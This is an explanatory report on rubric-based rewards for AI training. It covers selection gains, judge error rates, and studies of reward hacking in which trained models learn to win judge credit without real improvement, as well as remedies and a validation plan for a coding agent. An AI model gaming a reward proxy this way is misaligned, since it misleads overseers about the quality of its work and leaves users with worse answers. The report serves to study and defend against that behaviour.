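In *Rubrics as Rewards*, an early account of the method, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested it in medicine and science. One of their questions is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer is about 150, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. Suppose a model does the calculation properly and recommends all 780 units. The table shows how that response would score with the weights from one version of the training.

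| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the right formula | 1.0 | Yes |
| Recommends about 150 units over four hours | 1.0 | No |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 0.7 | No |
| Shows the calculation and then notes the lower dose | 0.7 | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | Yes |
| Says that the result calls for caution | 0.3 | No |
| Warns about correcting the acidity too fast | 0.9 | No |

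The reward is 1.7 ÷ 5.3, or 0.32, so a response that recommends five times the safe dose still gets about a third of the marks. In training, the model writes 16 responses to each question, and the process makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The dangerous response would therefore become more likely if most of the other 15 scored below 0.32.

Gunjal and colleagues compared rubric rewards with rewards from a judge that marked each response from 1 to 10 without a rubric. In the best rubric version, the judge read the criteria and gave a single overall mark instead of adding up the weights. The model trained this way scored up to 31 per cent higher, in relative terms, on HealthBench and 7 per cent higher on a multiple-choice science test. HealthBench also uses rubrics, so the gain on the science test is better evidence that the model learned more than how to satisfy a rubric. Criteria written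 for each question worked better than a fixed list of general criteria used for every question.

### What a weak rubric buys

Suppose a rubric score correlates with the usefulness of an AI's work at only 0.2, about as strongly as FFT scores did with underlying value-added in MET mathematics. The simplest way to use it is to let the model make several attempts at a task and keep the one with the highest score. The calculation for an overseer choosing among ten actions extends to any number of attempts, n. Choosing by score does nothing, on average, to the part of the outcome that is unrelated to the score. If scores and outcomes jointly follow a bell curve with correlation r, the gain in SDs of the outcome is therefore:

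expected gain = r × expected highest of n draws from a standard bell curve

The highest of 16 draws averages 1.77 SD above the mean, so the gain is 0.2 × 1.77, or 0.35 SD. That would move the typical result from the 50th percentile of the model's attempts to about the 64th.

| Attempts | Expected highest score | Gain if r = 0.2 | Gain if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 SD | 0.11 SD | 0.28 SD |
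| 4 | 1.03 SD | 0.21 SD | 0.51 SD |
| 16 | 1.77 SD | 0.35 SD | 0.88 SD |
| 100 | 2.51 SD | 0.50 SD | 1.25 SD |

Even a weak rubric is useful if attempts are easy to generate, but improving the rubric helps more than adding attempts. When r is 0.2, going from 16 attempts to 100 adds 0.15 SD, while raising r to 0.5 with the same 16 attempts adds 0.53 SD.

The r in this formula has to be measured across attempts at the same task. Easy tasks tend to produce both high scores and good results, so a rubric can correlate well with outcomes across tasks of varying difficulty and still be useless for choosing between two attempts at one of them.

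*Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) tested rubrics as a way to choose among attempted fixes on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with tests that a correct fix should pass. For each problem, an AI agent explored the code and wrote a rubric. A judge then used the rubric to score 16 attempted fixes without running them.

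| Model writing the patches | Random patch passes | Best-scored patch passes | At least one of 16 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 22.6% | 40.6% | 51.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | 39.6% | 54.2% | 65.6% |

The rubric captured 63 per cent of the possible improvement for the first model and 56 per cent for the second. Under the bell-curve model, a score with a correlation of 0.2 would capture about 20 per cent, so the rubric scores were much better predictors of whether code passes its tests. Software may be a favourable case, because a judge can often see from the code whether a fix will work.

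### What changes once training starts

Training on rubric scores changes what the model writes, whereas picking the best of 16 attempts only selects from what it already writes. A developer might measure r on a thousand ordinary responses, in which well-organized answers tend to be more useful. The model may then learn to open every answer with a tidy bulleted summary, which meets the criterion "well-organized" whatever the summary contains. The original sample had few such answers, so the measured r doesn't show whether the rubric score predicts their usefulness. This is another case of Goodhart's law, but a model in training can try far more ways to raise its score than a teacher can.

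In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the rise in a model's rubric score reflected real improvement. They trained a small language model on medical and science rubrics, once with a weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models from different companies applied the same rubrics to the same responses. Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and calculated what share, by weight, all three panel members rejected.

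| Training judge | Agreement with panel before training | New credits rejected, medicine | New credits rejected, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% medicine, 76% science | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92% in both | 15–21% | 19–28% |

Before training, the weaker judge agreed with the panel on 83 per cent of its medical verdicts. During training, the share of its new credits that were wrong by the panel's standard rose from 39 per cent to nearly two-thirds. A developer who checked the judge only at the start would have missed this rise. Some of the initial errors may be due to chance, because a judge that is inconsistent on borderline criteria will sometimes credit one for no good reason, but the rise is harder to explain by chance. With the stronger judge, the share showed no upward trend.

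Results on HealthBench, whose rubrics were not used in training, followed the same pattern. The model trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end.

### Errors in applying the rubric and gaps in the rubric

Wrongly crediting a criterion is an error in applying the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 of these errors into three groups of similar size. In 36 per cent of cases, the criterion had several parts and the judge accepted a response that met only some of them. In 35 per cent, the judge gave credit for something the response implied but never stated. In the rest, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. In the bicarbonate example, a careless judge might make the first kind of error by crediting the fourth criterion because the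 response shows the calculation, although it never mentions the lower dose. The reward would then rise from 0.32 to 0.45.

The weaker judge made about seven times as many errors as the stronger one, but the proportions of each type of error were nearly the same. This suggests that a better judge makes the same kinds of mistakes, but less often.

Some LLM judges may not be reading closely. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) found that judges often kept the same verdict when either the response or the criterion was reversed. It also found that a classifier could partly predict verdicts from the rubric text alone, which is less worrying because it could simply reflect that some criteria are harder to meet than others.

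A rubric can also fail because it leaves something out, even when the judge applies it correctly. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model trained with the stronger judge to the same model before rubric training. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4 per cent when it did not. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

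The researchers suspect that the rubrics focused too much on what to include and too little on what to avoid. Criteria that reward including something carried 90 per cent of the weight, and criteria that require accuracy or the absence of something carried 9 per cent. During training, the share of criteria that the model met rose from 28 to 43 per cent for the first kind and fell from 52 to 50 per cent for the second. Responses grew longer and contained more false claims. These results fit the explanation but don't prove it, because the researchers didn't retrain the model with rebalanced rubrics. They also ran each setting only once.

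The stronger judge still reduced the loss in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. A developer can't infer from a high HealthBench score that the remaining loss is gone, because three-quarters of the weight in HealthBench's rubrics also goes to presence criteria.

Scores also depend on who writes the rubric. *RubricRAG* (2026) reports that scores from AI-written rubrics correlated at only 0.33 to 0.55 with scores from human-written rubrics.

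### Remedies and how much they help

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) propose leaving out a random selection of the rubric's criteria at each training step, so that a trick that satisfies one criterion doesn't raise the score every time. The method scores all 16 responses to a question on the same remaining criteria, which keeps the comparison between them fair.

The researchers trained models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they had a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, score the models on questions from other sources. Without dropout, the stronger judge's medical score for the largest model peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising and reached 72 per cent. The table gives the stronger judge's scores for that model.

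| Training | Medicine, peak | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% of criteria dropped | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% of criteria dropped | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Late in training, scores were up to 7 points higher with dropout than without it in science and, for a smaller model, 3 points higher in medicine. But dropout only slowed the decline. In science, the model trained with half the criteria dropped still lost 16 points from its peak by step 600. Stopping full-rubric training at its peak would have produced a better model than dropout did later on. Dropout is therefore most useful when a developer can't tell where the peak is. Dropping similar criteria together worked even better, because a near-duplicate left in the rubric can keep rewarding the same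 trick. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the responses made results worse.

Dropout doesn't add anything that the rubric lacks. RubricArmor, which Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, describe, looks for the gaps before training begins:

1. An attacking model writes a response that meets every criterion but contains a serious defect. For example, it correctly names Paris as the capital of France and adds that Paris is in Asia.
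2. A separate judge confirms that the defect is there and matters.
3. A repair model revises the rubric so that the response loses marks.
4. A reviewing model checks that the valid criteria have survived, and the cycle starts again, for up to seven rounds.

The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of responses where one was known to be better. The repaired rubrics gave the better response the higher score 77.1 per cent of the time, against 74.0 per cent for the best competing method and 70.1 per cent for rubrics a model wrote in one go. The repairs hardly increased the number of criteria. When the researchers trained three small models on the rubrics, RubricArmor came first in 13 of 15 comparisons, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Some margins were small. On one benchmark, the smallest model scored 65.2 with RubricArmor, 64.4 with the best competitor and 63.2 before training.

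Developers can also put checkable results back into the reward. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes a study that used checkable rewards for questions with definite answers and rubric rewards for open-ended ones. This combination worked better than either type of reward alone.

The studies of exploitation, dropout and downstream training with RubricArmor checked their results against another AI judge, not a real outcome, and no patient followed the medical advice. The Rubric Dropout paper correctly points out that a fixed bias in the stronger judge couldn't make its score fall while the training judge's score rose. But a bias that grows as the model's writing changes could. Mahmoud and colleagues found that their panel agreed with human experts about as much as experts usually agree with one another. This supports the panel's verdicts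 on single criteria, but it doesn't show that meeting the criteria makes anyone healthier. Studies of AI raters have also found that AI judges share many of their errors, so a model could learn to exploit a weakness that every judge in the study has.

### Checks against real use

Software is one of the few areas where researchers have compared automated scores of AI work with the decisions of the people who would use it. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project, to review 296 AI-written patches for three open-source projects. They weren't told whether a person or an AI had written each patch. The maintainers would have accepted only about half of the patches that passed SWE-bench Verified's automated tests.

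Maintainers are inconsistent too, so METR also gave them patches by human programmers that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68 per cent of those. METR divided the AI approval rates by 0.68 and still found them about 24 percentage points below the test scores. Maintainers rejected some patches for poor style, but others because they broke other code or didn't fix the problem. Unlike most human programmers, the agents had one attempt and no feedback. The newest model in the study dated from 2025, so the size of the gap may have changed since then.

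The study of rubric-based selection treated passing the tests as the real outcome, but METR treated it as a proxy that needed checking. Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI notes that projects write them to check one particular change, so they may reject a different solution that works. METR looked for this in 27 problems and found it in only 1.

Companies with many users can check scores against live experiments, in which they randomly give some users a new version of a product. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) describes such a check on an assistant at Meta. A classifier read each version's replies to a fixed set of conversations and estimated how likely users were to come back within six hours. In 113 later comparisons between versions, the raw score pointed in the wrong direction 31 times. The researchers had also used earlier experiments to convert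 the score into a prediction. They left that conversion unchanged for the same 113 comparisons, and its predictions never pointed in the wrong direction.

Nearly all of the improvement came from comparisons between models of different capability levels. The conversion included capability level as an input, which corrected a consistent error in the raw score. When both models were at the same level, the conversion was right 25 times and the raw score 23 times. During training, a developer mostly compares versions of one model, so this correction would help little. Also, the outcome measured was engagement, which isn't the same as usefulness.

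Other results vary widely. In *LLM-based User-Product Relevance Evaluation for Dynamic Product Advertising* (2026), one summary of an AI judge's ratings correlated at 0.94 with a measure of customers' purchases and other desired actions, while another summary of the same ratings correlated at only 0.55. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, found a much weaker link in 183 experiments with news headlines, which compared clicks with an AI judge's ratings of how clearly each headline told readers what they would get. After correction for noise, changes in the rating explained 2.3 per cent of the variation in changes in clicks, a correlation of about 0.15. Clear headlines don't necessarily attract clicks, so this was a hard test, but it shows that a precise score can be nearly useless for predicting a particular outcome.

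Schultzberg also shows how a small bias can reverse a result. Suppose a new version of a model raises the share of good answers from 63 to 65 per cent. The judge recognizes 90 per cent of the old version's good answers but only 87 per cent of the new one's, perhaps because the style is unfamiliar. It wrongly passes 5 per cent of bad answers from both:

- old version: 0.90 × 63 + 0.05 × 37 = 58.55 per cent
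- new version: 0.87 × 65 + 0.05 × 35 = 58.30 per cent

The better model gets the lower score. Testing it on more questions only makes the wrong answer more precise.

High accuracy can also be misleading. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) points out that in published collections of website experiments, the new design usually won. A judge that always preferred the new design would be right about 75 to 85 per cent of the time, but its choices wouldn't help the company distinguish good new designs from bad ones.

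### A validation plan for a coding agent

Suppose a company wants to train a coding agent on a rubric that covers how the agent investigates a bug, how narrowly it changes the code and whether it checks its work. To measure the outcome, maintainers who see neither the rubric nor its score mark each patch from 0 to 100 for how close it is to acceptable. The company could test the rubric in five stages.

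1. *Audit the scores.* Draw 100 pieces of work at random and have experts rescore them without seeing the judge's verdicts. The audit formula for teacher ratings then gives the reliability of the judge's scores, and comparing the averages shows whether the judge is lenient. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) describes an audit of this kind, in which three psychologists rescored 100 records of agents' work. The judge matched them on 91.8 per cent of items, and its commonest error was giving full credit for a criterion that the agent had partly met. The company should rescore another 50 pieces from the top tenth of scores and analyse them separately, because training will push the agent towards work like that.

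2. *Set outcomes aside.* Use one group of tasks to write and revise the rubric, and don't look at the maintainers' marks for the rest until the rubric, the judge and the analysis are final. If the company changes the rubric after seeing those marks, it needs new tasks.

3. *Measure the correlation.* To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of r at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the company needs this many independent observations, where ln is the natural logarithm:

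   n = (2.80 ÷ (0.5 × ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r))))² + 3

For r = 0.2, this gives (2.80 ÷ 0.203)² + 3, or about 194 tasks. The agent should attempt each task twice, and the company should correlate the difference in scores with the difference in maintainers' marks, which removes the effect of task difficulty. This requires 388 reviews, more than METR's whole study. If the maintainers' marks had a reliability of only 0.5, a true correlation of 0.2 would show up as 0.14, and the company would need about 390 tasks. Even a successful test leaves much uncertainty. With 194 tasks and an observed correlation of 0.20, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.06 to 0.33.

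4. *Intervene.* Have the agent make 16 attempts at each of about 130 new tasks. Send the maintainers the best-scored attempt and another picked at random, without saying which is which. That is enough to detect the 0.35 SD gain that the selection formula predicts for r = 0.2. Then train two copies of the agent, one on the real scores and one on the same scores shuffled among the attempts, and compare their work on new tasks. The shuffled copy is needed because, as Mahmoud and colleagues note, models sometimes improve even when the reward is meaningless. Training runs also differ by chance, so the company should repeat the comparison if it can afford to.

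5. *Keep checking during training.* A second judge can score the work every 25 steps or so, and maintainers can review about 130 patches at a few longer intervals. The company should compare average marks and not rely on r, because scores bunch together near the maximum as training goes on. In the Rubric Dropout study, the largest medical model reached 98 per cent of the available reward late in training, which leaves little variation for anything to correlate with. If the rubric score rises between two reviews and the maintainers' marks don't, the company should stop and go back to the earlier version.

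The last stage has to continue after release. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) shows that people change their requests when the model changes, so results on a fixed set of tasks may not hold in live use. If the company starts accepting high-scoring patches without review, it will stop learning whether high scores still mean good work. Schultzberg proposes continuing to fully check a random share of those patches.
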